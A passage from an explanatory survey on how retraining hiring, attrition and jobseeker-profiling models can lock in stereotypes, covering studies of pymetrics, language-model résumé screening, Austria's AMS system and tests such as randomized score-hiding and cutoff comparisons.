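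Under certain conditions on pay and profits, more workers provably train at the optimal point than at any stable point, and the employer earns more. The advantage is large when the reward for the better job is high. For example, if some standard passes 90% of qualified workers and 10% of unqualified ones, an employer at a stable point earns at most about 56% of what it would at the optimal point. When pay is low, the advantage may be slight.

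The difference between the groups' training rates is also close to zero at every optimal point if the groups are identical, pay is high, the test separates qualified from unqualified workers almost perfectly, and a bad placement costs as much as a good one earns. In some of the same markets, a pair of stable points can leave the groups' training rates almost as far apart as possible. An employer that anticipates the response has a reason to raise the share of qualified workers in both groups, while one that only reacts to the latest data has no such reason for either group.

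Somerstep and colleagues then simulated a more realistic market in which skill varies by degree and improving it costs workers progressively more. With a fixed wage, the optimal policy again produced more qualified workers, but workers as a whole were better off under the stable policy after subtracting the cost of improving their skills. If pay stays the same, workers can only lose from a higher standard, because it reduces everyone's chance of getting the job. The employer in this simulation must therefore have raised its standard to get more effort from workers, leaving them worse off. In the running example, by contrast, Group B gains because the optimal standard is lower than the one it faced before.

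In further simulations, competition between employers determined wages, and the value of hiring people from one group depended on how many the employer hired from the other. Workers again tended to be more skilled but worse off under the optimal policy, although skill did not always rise. The policy no longer noticeably reduced discrimination. This may be partly because improving their skills was harder for the minority in these simulations, while the theorems about fairness assume identical groups. The parameters were invented, so the simulations show that the benefits can disappear but not how often they would in a real labor market.

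### When the starting error fades

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee covers only models with a weak influence on the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle down when the influence is strong, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. In a workplace it might be the quality of someone's work under average management. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for a person with given features is

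outcome = α f\* + β f(t)

Here f\* is the stable signal, α is its weight, f(t) is the person's current score, and β is the effect of the score on the outcome. (This β is a single number, unrelated to Coate and Loury's β(s).) The best prediction of an outcome, measured by squared error, is its average. Developers often add a penalty δ on large predictions, and this divides the result by 1 + δ. Retraining therefore gives

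f(t+1) = (α f\* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ)

The score converges to α f\*/(1 + δ − β) from any other starting value if and only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

Suppose employees receive performance ratings out of 100, and the part of a rating that doesn't depend on the model, α f\*, is 30. Managers give better training and assignments to people with higher scores, so each point of score adds half a point to the rating (β = 0.5, with no penalty). An employee with an initial score of 40 gets a rating of 30 + 20 = 50. Retraining makes 50 the new score, which leads to a rating of 55, then 57.5, and so on toward 60. An employee who wrongly started at 80 would drop to 70, then 65, and also approach 60. The gap from 60 halves every round, so a mistake in the first model has no lasting effect.

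The final score is twice the model-independent part, but it is accurate, because an employee with a score of 60 gets a rating of 60. If β is the same for everyone, employees are also ranked correctly. Someone whose independent part is 33 ends at 66 and ranks above someone whose part is 30, who ends at 60. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the order of people or items but not their absolute values. The order is enough for choosing the ten best candidates, but it is less useful for deciding whether anyone falls below a fixed level, because the size of the scores depends on how managers respond to them.

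The ranking can go wrong when β differs between people, a case that Hardt also analyzes. Suppose that managers respond a little less to the scores of employees in a second group, so that β is 0.4 for them. An employee in this group whose independent part is 30 ends at 30/0.6 = 50, ten points below an equally good colleague in the first group, who ends at 60. Even someone in the second group with an independent part of 33 ends at 55, still behind that weaker colleague. Every starting point leads to this gap, so it is not lock-in, and the employer can close it only by changing how managers respond. Hardt shows that comparing successive models can reveal β, so the difference between the groups can be measured.

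A penalty on large predictions narrows the gap but also lowers ratings. With δ = 0.5, the scores of the two equally good employees settle at 30 and 27.3 instead of 60 and 50, and their ratings at 45 and 40.9. The ratings are closer together because the scores now have less influence on what happens to people, and lower because some of that influence was good training. The penalty is essential when β is 1 or more. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, scores would rise every round without limit, while a penalty of 0.5 would hold them at 100.

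Hardt's result requires outcomes to respond linearly to scores, although it extends to some nonlinear responses if the developer chooses a matching loss function. It also requires every kind of person to remain in the data, though the model can change how often each appears. An employer that stops hiring from a group violates this second condition, so the starting error doesn't fade when that group's outcomes are missing from the data.

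### Why retraining can leave a stereotype in place

In the running example, the starting error persists even when the employer has everyone's outcomes, because the response jumps at the 40% threshold instead of following a straight line. The table compares this response with the ratings example, where β is 0.5.

| Round | Score, starting at 40 | Score, starting at 80 | Belief, starting at 39% | Belief, starting at 41% |
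|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 32% | 64% |
| 2 | 55 | 65 | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 32% | 64% |
| Eventually | 60 | 60 | 32% | 64% |

Repeated retraining eliminates a starting difference of 40 points between two scores, but widens a two-point difference between beliefs to 32 points, where it remains. A straight line with a slope below 1 meets the diagonal, where predictions equal outcomes, only once. A response that jumps upward can meet it both below and above the jump. The welders' response jumps downward, because a high prediction of leaving makes them stay, and it never meets the diagonal. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the running example, because an arbitrarily small change in belief around 40% has a large effect.

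Away from the jump, retraining corrects small misjudgments, so each stable belief looks secure. A developer who tested the system with small changes would find that it always returned to the same belief and might conclude that it was measuring a fixed feature of the group.

Lock-in can also arise from how managers use scores after hiring. Suppose the company that gave its 200 commuters less training had a rule that anyone with a predicted risk of quitting above 30% got ten hours instead of forty. If a model predicted a 31% risk for commuters, 40% of them would quit, and if it predicted 29%, 20% would quit. Either model would be stable after one round of retraining.

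Replacing the cutoff with a gradual rule would remove the jump but might not solve the problem. Suppose that training falls steadily from forty hours to ten as the predicted risk rises from 20% to 40%, and that the quit rate rises steadily from 20% to 40% as hours fall. A predicted risk of 25% would then lead to 32.5 hours and a quit rate of 25%, and a predicted risk of 35% would lead to 17.5 hours and a quit rate of 35%. Every prediction between 20% and 40% would come true. In Hardt's terms, β is 1 in this range and the model-independent part is zero, so retraining would not move the prediction back toward the truth about commuters.

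Better data would not change the stereotype in the running example, because even a full count of group B's qualifications every year would still give 32%. Complete data would correct an untested belief, and fresh data would correct the outdated beliefs of some employers in the laboratory experiments, but the belief about group B is already tested and up to date. A larger model or more careful fitting would estimate the same 32% more precisely.

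*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to hiring rules that use many features, again assuming that the employer learns everyone's qualifications. In this model, a group's starting qualification rate can determine the rate it settles at. If some rule identifies qualified workers perfectly, however, retraining on the results has only one outcome in which any workers train, and it is the best one.

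They also show that retraining can favor one group when the employer applies one rule to everyone, regardless of group. Suppose two groups of equal size have different kinds of résumés, so that a rule that is perfect for one group misjudges a tenth of the qualified and a tenth of the unqualified workers in the other. If a good placement earns more than a bad one costs, the employer does best with the rule that suits whichever group currently has more qualified workers. With a reward of 0.8 and evenly spread training costs, 80% of that group then trains. In the other group, the skill raises a worker's chance of the job by only 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%, so 64% train. Even the smallest initial lead is enough to produce this gap. If a bad placement costs more than a good one earns, the employer prefers the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified workers. That group then overtakes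 the other, the employer switches rules, and the lead keeps switching between the groups.

The number of years of records an employer retrains on also affects which stable point a group reaches. Suppose 64% of a trusted group usually trains, but a local college closes for a year and the share falls to 30%. An employer that retrains only on the latest year will tighten its standard, and the group will be stuck at 32% after the college reopens. An employer that averages five years will estimate 57.2% and keep its standard, and the group will recover. But averaging can also hold back a distrusted group. If an unusually good year raises its share from 32% to 45%, an employer that uses only the latest year will relax the standard, and the group will move to 64% and stay there. The five-year average will be only 34.6%, so an employer that uses it will keep the stricter standard, and the group will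 return to 32%.

Combining records from different years can also hide how workers respond to the employer's policy. Suppose a dominant employer places group B workers with unclear results in one year out of four, and workers hear of each year's policy before deciding whether to train. The share who train will be 64% in that year and 32% in the others, an average of exactly 40%. At 40%, the employer neither gains nor loses on average by placing workers with unclear results, so a model fitted to the combined records will show no difference between the policies. Separate records for each year would show that the employer earned 0.496 per worker in the year it placed them and 0.128 in each of the others.

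## Where these loops can arise in systems now in use

A model's predictions can reinforce its errors only if three conditions hold. Its score must influence a decision, the decision must change the recorded outcome or prevent one from being recorded, and developers must train the next model on those records. If any condition fails, the system may still be unfair or inaccurate, but retraining won't entrench the fault. The evidence for each condition differs greatly between four kinds of system.

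| System | Score changes the decision | Decision changes the record | Next model learns from that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's screening tests | Very likely, since recruiters seldom look at low scorers | Yes, because rejected applicants leave no record of work | Unknown |
| Language models reading résumés | Likely, though researchers have measured it only in simulations | Yes, for the same reason | Only if the employer feeds results back |
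| Profiling of jobseekers in Austria | Planned, with advisers free to overrule | Plausible, never measured | Planned, but the agency has scrapped the system |
| Attrition and performance scores | Untested for live products | Likely, because managers can affect who quits | Likely, because the employer holds the records |

### A vendor's screening tests

Large employers often buy their screening software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one of them, pymetrics, for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

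Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and appetite for risk. A model scores their play from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends people who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications get no recommendation. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. They did not see the employers' final decisions, and employers used the scores in different ways. They note that in smaller applicant pools, people ranked in the bottom half still make the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

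The way pymetrics trains its models matters most for a possible loop. For each client, it compares game records from at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the client, with random profiles from its database. The training label therefore records whether someone belongs to the chosen group, and it reflects job performance only if the client chose those employees for their performance.

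An invented example shows how such a model could reinforce itself. Suppose 60% of the chosen staff play a certain game cautiously, compared with half of the profiles in the database, and caution makes no difference to the work. With equal numbers of staff and random profiles, a model that uses only this feature gives cautious players a score of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55 and everyone else 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44. If the cutoff is 0.5, the model recommends only cautious players. If the client then replaces a third of its staff with people the model recommends, 73% of the staff will be cautious, and a refitted model will give scores of 0.59 and 0.35. The second model will separate staff from outsiders better than the first, although nobody has learned anything about who does the job well. Hiring some bold players would show that caution makes no difference. Bommasani and colleagues do not describe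 whether pymetrics refits its models on people its earlier models selected, so the refitting step is conjecture.

### Disparities by position and repeated rejection

American regulators check for discrimination by comparing each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. With all its positions pooled, pymetrics passes this test. It recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, so the lowest ratio is about 0.9.

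Discrimination law is applied to individual jobs, however, and Bommasani and colleagues find different results when they analyze each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications, respectively. If both groups had been recommended for those positions as often as the most favored group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI summary by the same researchers. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected positions is probably higher.

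A disparity does not by itself create a loop. Overall, pymetrics recommended more than half of Black applicants, so its clients as a whole had the chance to see Black employees at work, unlike the firm that hired five members of a group and then no more. The missing records belong mainly to people who played pymetrics' games in a particular style, although at some positions the model may also have left few Black or Asian hires to learn from.

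The same people also tended to fail repeatedly. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would fail at all four and fewer than 0.02% at all ten. This is partly because applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics judges the same record of play each time. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

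About 84% of applicants applied only once, and about 2% applied to four or more positions. Only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% of them who were rejected everywhere is about 21 people. To see what would happen if people applied more widely, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each person in the sample. But when the researchers limited each person to models that plausibly suited them, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

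For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common than would be expected if the companies had decided independently, and the researchers suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may come from employers sharing a single vendor. But the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and even completely separate employers would tend to reject the weaker ones more often.

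The data include no measure of applicants' quality or later job performance. The people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may therefore have been good or poor candidates, and it is unknown whether the people its models picked did well. The study shows that one vendor's models reject the same people more often than chance would predict. This is a condition for a belief about applicants to go untested across the market, but the study cannot show that the belief is false.

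### Language models that read résumés

Language models could produce the same correlation without a shared vendor, because their developers train them on similar data. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral. They compared each model's base version, which only predicts text, with its post-trained version, which is further trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant.

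Bone and colleagues used data on real vacancies and careers to generate job vacancies and pairs of applicant profiles for 76 occupations. Each model chose which of the two applicants to call for an interview. They then varied one profile's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and repeated each choice 20 times, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

Post-training made the models better at picking applicants whose skills and experience matched the vacancy. It also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants whom all ten models turned down rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because of age.

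The rise to 17.3% is partly a result of better judgment. Each choice was between two people, so ten perfect judges would agree on every pair and all reject the same half of the applicants. The age bias is harder to explain this way, because the profiles differed only in dates and names. For one family of models, Bone and colleagues traced the bias to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers. That stage also brought the biggest improvement in matching people to jobs. All the applicants were synthetic, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the results may not apply to the larger commercial models that employers can use.

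With general language models, the loop from score to retraining is missing a different step than at pymetrics. The developer doesn't normally learn whether the person its model recommended did well, and the employer usually doesn't retrain the model. A loop within one employer would require the model to be given a log of past hires, as in the hiring game that Wu and colleagues gave to language models, or to be fine-tuned on the employer's staff records. Across a whole market, however, an error can survive without retraining. If only one employer wrongly avoids older applicants, others will hire them and see that they do well, but if every employer uses a model with the same bias, few will have the records that would show it to be wrong.

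Applicants can complete another kind of loop by changing their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They then asked the models to compare the versions as a recruiter would. After controlling for content quality, the major models showed a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own versions over the human ones. Results were mixed when models compared their own versions with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own over those of Meta's LLaMA, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

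In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The model's preference for its own résumés over human-written ones fell by 17% to 63% when it was told to ignore where a résumé came from, or when it voted alongside smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own writing.

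Xu and colleagues warn that if these advantages lasted over many rounds of hiring, they could cause "lock-in", with the favored style becoming entrenched among applicants. This is a conjecture based on simulated shortlists; the study did not observe applicants changing tools. It is plausible, since applicants who learn which model an employer uses have a reason to use it too. But if everyone did so, nobody would have an advantage, and employers would learn less about applicants from their résumés. During the transition, employers would hire few people who write their own résumés and so would not learn how well those people work.

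### Austria's profiling of jobseekers

Many public employment services have limited budgets for training and counseling, and some use statistical models to decide who gets them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), a study of the German case, describes the practice as increasingly common. The Austrian agency, AMS, has published enough about its system to trace nearly every step in a possible loop.

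*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the AMS model, a set of logistic regressions that turn a weighted sum of a jobseeker's characteristics into a probability. The model predicts whether a jobseeker will get at least 90 days of unsubsidized work within seven months (the short-term outcome) and, separately, whether they will get at least 180 days within two years (the long-term outcome). People with a short-term chance above 66% go into the high group, people with a long-term chance below 25% go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

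The features include sex, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, the regional labor market and whether the person has taken part in the agency's own programs. For example, a young Austrian man might have only compulsory schooling, do service work in a district with plenty of jobs, and have worked for most of the past four years with one brief spell of unemployment. The published equation gives him a sum of 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% chance of finding work and puts him in the high group. If he had taken a training course while unemployed, the equation would subtract 0.21, and his chance would drop to 63%, in the middle group. A job-search or similar support program would instead subtract 0.57 and lower his chance to 54%.

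The courses may not have harmed anyone, because advisers probably sent people to them who were already struggling. The model was built only to predict outcomes, so it does not separate the effect of a course from the reasons someone was sent on it. Once the agency used the model's scores to allocate courses, a jobseeker's course history would partly reflect an earlier score, and the next model would treat that history as a fact about the jobseeker.

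In *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, the agency's own presentation, Marte-Huainigg (2020) explains how the agency meant to use the groups. It would save money on the high group and concentrate resources on the middle one. The low group would get a separate counseling and support service, but groups that politicians had singled out, such as people over 50, would remain eligible for funding whatever their scores. Nobody under 25 would go into the low group. Advisers would have to discuss the result with the jobseeker but could overrule it. The agency would process about 1.2 million cases afresh every year, so new outcomes would feed back into the model.

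Two opposite loops could have followed. If extra help got people in the middle group into work, the next model would rate similar people higher, and they might lose the help that had made the difference. If the service for the low group worked less well than the training it replaced, its members would find less work, and the model would appear to have been right about them. If training did little for them anyway, their low scores would have had no such effect. The presentation says that the system reveals disadvantages in the labor market but does not cause them. That is true of a model fitted to records from before its use, but it may stop being true afterwards. The agency's usual checks would not have helped much in detecting such effects. Its predictions were right about 80% of the time, but a self-fulfilling model would also achieve that figure, and the agency's target for the success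 of training counted only the middle group.

The Austrian system was never introduced nationwide, so it is unknown which loop, if any, would have arisen. The agency planned to introduce it at the start of 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. According to the VwGH, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the ban would take effect on January 1, 2021 unless the agency had a suitable legal basis by then. Another court annulled the ban in September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the system's continued use, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the agency had to delete everything in 2020. It also reports that the agency's head, Johannes Kopf, has said the agency won't revive the system and would probably use AI today instead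 of regression.

Researchers can still examine the model's predictions. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) carried out the model's first empirical fairness evaluation, using data about young jobseekers in Vienna. Such an evaluation can compare how a model treats different groups, but the effect of the model's scores on later unemployment would show up only after years of use. Because the label covers two years, outcomes for people profiled in 2021 would not have been complete until 2023.

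### Scores for attrition and performance

Scores for current employees can feed back faster and more completely than those from any of the systems above. For example, whether someone with a high attrition score leaves becomes a training label within months. The employer keeps outcomes for everyone it scores, so the missing-data route matters less and the treatment route matters more.

The experiments at the retail chain and the spa chain suggest that managers can change this label and will act on a list of names. Evidence of what managers do with a live model's scores is missing.

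Performance scores have another weakness, because the supervisor who sees the score often gives the rating used as the label. An employer could hide the score from whoever gives the rating, or use a label that doesn't depend on opinion, such as items scanned per minute. But the cashiers' scanning speed varied with their manager, so even an objective label can reflect how managers treat people.

### What a vendor can change that an employer cannot

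A small employer acting alone can hardly affect whether workers train, as the running example showed. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a way to measure such influence. They define a firm's performative power as the most that it could change people's data, on average, by changing its algorithm:

P = the largest value, over every change f the firm could make, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

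Here z(u) is the current data about person u, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm made change f. The researcher chooses which data count and how to measure distance. Hardt and colleagues developed the idea for online platforms, such as a video site whose recommendations affect what people watch. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) list job application screening among the predictions that influence people's lives.

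In the running example, suppose the data record only whether each member of group B trains. Employers currently refuse the group the benefit of the doubt, and 32% train. A firm that decides the policy for a share m of the better jobs can change that figure by at most 0.32m, which is its performative power. One of 1,000 equal employers has a performative power of 0.00032, or about three workers in 10,000. A vendor whose clients offer a quarter of the better jobs has 0.08, just enough to make the generous policy break even. A vendor that decided for every employer would have 0.32 and could move the group from one stable belief to the other.

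Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can barely do better than fit its model to existing data, while one with a lot can gain by steering people. They also find that competition reduces this power, and that two firms offering perfect substitutes can both end up with none. That result assumes people can switch firms, but applicants cannot choose a rival vendor's test for the same job, so competition between vendors for employers would not protect them in the same way.

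The market looks concentrated. Bommasani and colleagues cite figures indicating that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the vendor HireVue in May 2023. But a vendor can have many clients without having performative power over workers' skills. Most of pymetrics' applicants encountered its games only once in four years, and it fitted a model to each client's staff. Applicants also had little way of knowing which style of play a model rewarded, so they could hardly train for it. A vendor like pymetrics is therefore more likely to create a loop through missing data, by keeping the same people out of many workplaces, than through applicants' decisions to acquire skills.

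Because a vendor serves many employers, it could find its models' mistakes with fewer trial hires per employer than one employer would need alone. Suppose 70% of the people a model rejects would succeed in the job. An employer that hired five of them could estimate that rate only to within about 40 percentage points. If 156 clients each hired one for a similar job, the vendor could estimate it to within about seven points. The vendor could also choose which applicants to try, because it can score any past applicant with all its models and identify those that most of the models reject.

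Scoring is the easy part of a trial. Clients must also accept the risk of hiring people the vendor advised against and report how those hires performed. Clients that compete for the same workers may not want to share those records, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling data through a common vendor could weaken competition in hiring.

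## How to tell whether a deployed model is locked in

A workforce model's accurate predictions show that it has found a fact about the workers only if outcomes would have been much the same had the employer never used it. The model's record can't support that premise, because it contains only what happened while the employer was using the model. Yet defenders usually point to this record when someone questions the model.

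The company that gave its 200 commuters ten hours of training instead of forty could make the same argument. Developers often measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random person who leaves above a random person who stays. Before managers saw the scores, commuters quit at the same rate as everyone else, so the model's AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. By the end of the year, 240 people had left and 760 had stayed. The model had flagged 80 of those who left and 120 of those who stayed, which gave it an AUC of 0.59. The AUC rose because 40 people who would otherwise have stayed had left.

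### Accuracy can rise while people do worse

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in medicine. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and keeps treating only the patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner, and the survival gap that the model predicted between the two groups widens.

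Their formal version has one treatment and one feature with two values. The hospital treats everyone or no one before the model is deployed, and only patients on one side of a threshold afterwards. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before, and harmful if some group does worse than it did before. They prove that a model can be both. If the hospital treats the patients with good predictions and the treatment helps everyone, the AUC cannot fall, however accurate the model was at first. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

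The same reasoning applies to an employer that uses scores to decide whom to train. A change in accuracy can mean different things, depending on what the employer did before it had the model.

| Who got training before | Who gets it now | If accuracy rises | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | People predicted to stay | Workers are worse off | Workers are better off |
| No one | People predicted to stay | Workers are better off | Workers are worse off |
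| Everyone | People predicted to leave | Workers are better off | Workers are worse off |
| No one | People predicted to leave | Workers are worse off | Workers are better off |

The commuters belong in the first row, where rising accuracy is a bad sign. The last row includes a case in which falling accuracy is a good sign, because it shows that support worked. Suppose a model correctly identifies 200 people with a 40% chance of leaving, while another 800 have a 20% chance, and extra support lowers the first group's chance to 20%. The AUC falls from 0.59 to 0.50, and 40 more people stay. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model had stopped working and might withdraw it. The table is a guide to interpretation and not a test, because employers rarely train everyone or no one, and the proofs don't cover those that start by training only some people.

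### Calibration, drift and selection rates

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 40% of the people it gives a 40% chance of leaving do leave. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated both on records from before its use and on records from afterwards, then either people got the same treatment as before, or the treatment changed only for people on whom it had no effect.

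A model that has been locked in for a few years will pass this check. The company's refitted model predicts that 40% of commuters will leave. That matched last year's records, when commuters got ten hours of training, and it matches this year's, because they got ten hours again. The first version caused the harm, so the newest one has changed nothing. To find the harm, the company would have to compare the prediction with records from before it had any model, when commuters got forty hours of training and 20% of them left. An employer that discards old records when it retrains its model can't make this comparison. Even with the old records, it would have to rule out other causes, such as a change in the local job market.

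Many developers also monitor drift, meaning changes over time in the data or in how features relate to outcomes. A locked-in system produces no drift, because each year's records look like the last. Fybish and Susnjak describe a detector that can separate drift caused by a model from drift with other causes. However, it is an experiment rather than monitoring, because it requires the developer to misclassify some people on purpose.

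Audits of selection rates compare groups. In the running example, employers place 71.2% of the trusted group in the better job and 12.8% of the distrusted group. The ratio of 0.18 is far below the 0.8 that American regulators look for, so an audit would flag the gap. It could not show whether the employers' belief had caused the difference in skill. But if employers distrusted both groups, 32% of each would train, employers would place 12.8% of each in the better job, and the ratio would be 1. An audit would find nothing wrong, even though twice as many people in each group could have been qualified. It would also miss the commuters, who were hired like anyone else and don't belong to a legally protected group.

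### Hiding or randomizing the scores

An employer can find out whether scores affect outcomes by hiding them from randomly chosen managers. If retention or performance differs between workers whose managers see the scores and workers whose managers don't, the scores caused the difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind for medical models, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model.

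Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign each person a favorable or unfavorable prediction at random, regardless of their features, and then compare the two groups' outcomes. Comparing people whom a real model scored high with people it scored low would not isolate the effect of the predictions, because any useful model gives different scores to people whose outcomes would have differed anyway. The test doesn't need a finished model, so an employer could run it while still collecting the data to build one.

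They also calculate how many people the test needs. If a share a of one group and a share b of the other have the outcome, the minimum number in each group is

n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the cutoff for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. For an increase in retention from 70% to 75%, this gives 613 people per group. With that number, however, the expected result lies exactly on the cutoff, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect, the usual target, takes about 1,250 people in each group. Detecting an increase of one point, from 70% to 71%, would take more than 32,000. A difference as large as the commuters' 20% and 40% needs only about 80, so the company could have discovered its mistake within a year by giving forty hours of training to 100 of its 200 commuters.

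The trial needs more people if the employer assigns managers instead of workers, because people who work for the same manager have similar outcomes. If each manager has 25 workers and differences between managers account for 5% of the variation in retention, the trial needs 2.2 times as many people, or about 2,750 workers under 110 managers in each group. Only large employers and vendors could run a trial large enough to detect a five-point effect.

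Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the people available. They found no dataset designed to study how predictions affect outcomes, so they reused one from a Japanese fashion site that had shown some items in random positions. Position affected how often people clicked on men's items but had no detectable effect for women's items. Even for men's items, their test detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000, partly because clicks were very rare. Their basic test compares averages, so it could also miss a score that encouraged some workers and discouraged others by the same amount.

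A trial may find no effect only because nobody used the scores. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluated an experiment in Swiss job centers that gave a random half of the caseworkers a statistical system to help them choose programs for jobseekers, but left the choice to them. According to the research network J-PAL's summary, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, 29% of jobseekers in both groups went into one of the programs with the best predictions. For nearly two-thirds of jobseekers, the caseworker never analyzed the prediction report. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what would have happened if caseworkers had followed the predictions. An employer running a similar trial should record whether managers opened the scores.

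Managers may also remember what they learned from the scores. If the company hid the scores from some managers after five years, those who had come to believe that commuters quit might still give them ten hours of training. Commuters would then do equally badly whether or not their managers saw the scores, and the company might conclude that its model was harmless. Assigning the training at random would avoid this problem because it does not depend on managers forgetting.

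### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

An employer that uses a cutoff may have created something close to an experiment, even if it has never run one. Under the earlier rule that cut training for anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, workers at 29% and 31% are almost alike in every other way, so most of any difference in how many leave must come from the training. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff and that nobody can adjust scores to move particular people across it.

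Outside the labor market, Wisconsin ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that predicted whether public school students in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to sort students into low, moderate and high risk. The state advised schools to help the high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who had received a prediction in eighth grade.

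The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. These figures alone are consistent with a system that helped the high-risk students, harmed them or made no difference. Perdomo and colleagues argue that in a system meant to direct help, a high-risk label should be a self-defeating prediction that raises a student's chance of graduating.

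To test this, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The state calculated an upper estimate of each student's chance of graduating, usually about three points above the prediction, and labeled the student high-risk if that upper estimate was below 78.5%. Among the 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimated gain from the moderate-risk label was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

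The labels may have helped, but the study cannot rule out that they had no effect. Later accounts leave out this uncertainty. The companion paper to Farina and Perdomo's work on stability treats the jump in graduation at the cutoff as a finding, while the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction* says the system "showed no effect". The lower end of the interval is more informative about lock-in. If the high-risk label had discouraged students or led teachers to give up on them, graduation would have dropped at the cutoff, and the data make a drop of more than about two points unlikely.

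This result applies only to students close to the cutoff. A student with a predicted chance of 30% would have been labeled high-risk under any plausible cutoff, so the comparison does not show how the label affected that student. The reasons for the effect, if there was one, are also unknown. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did.

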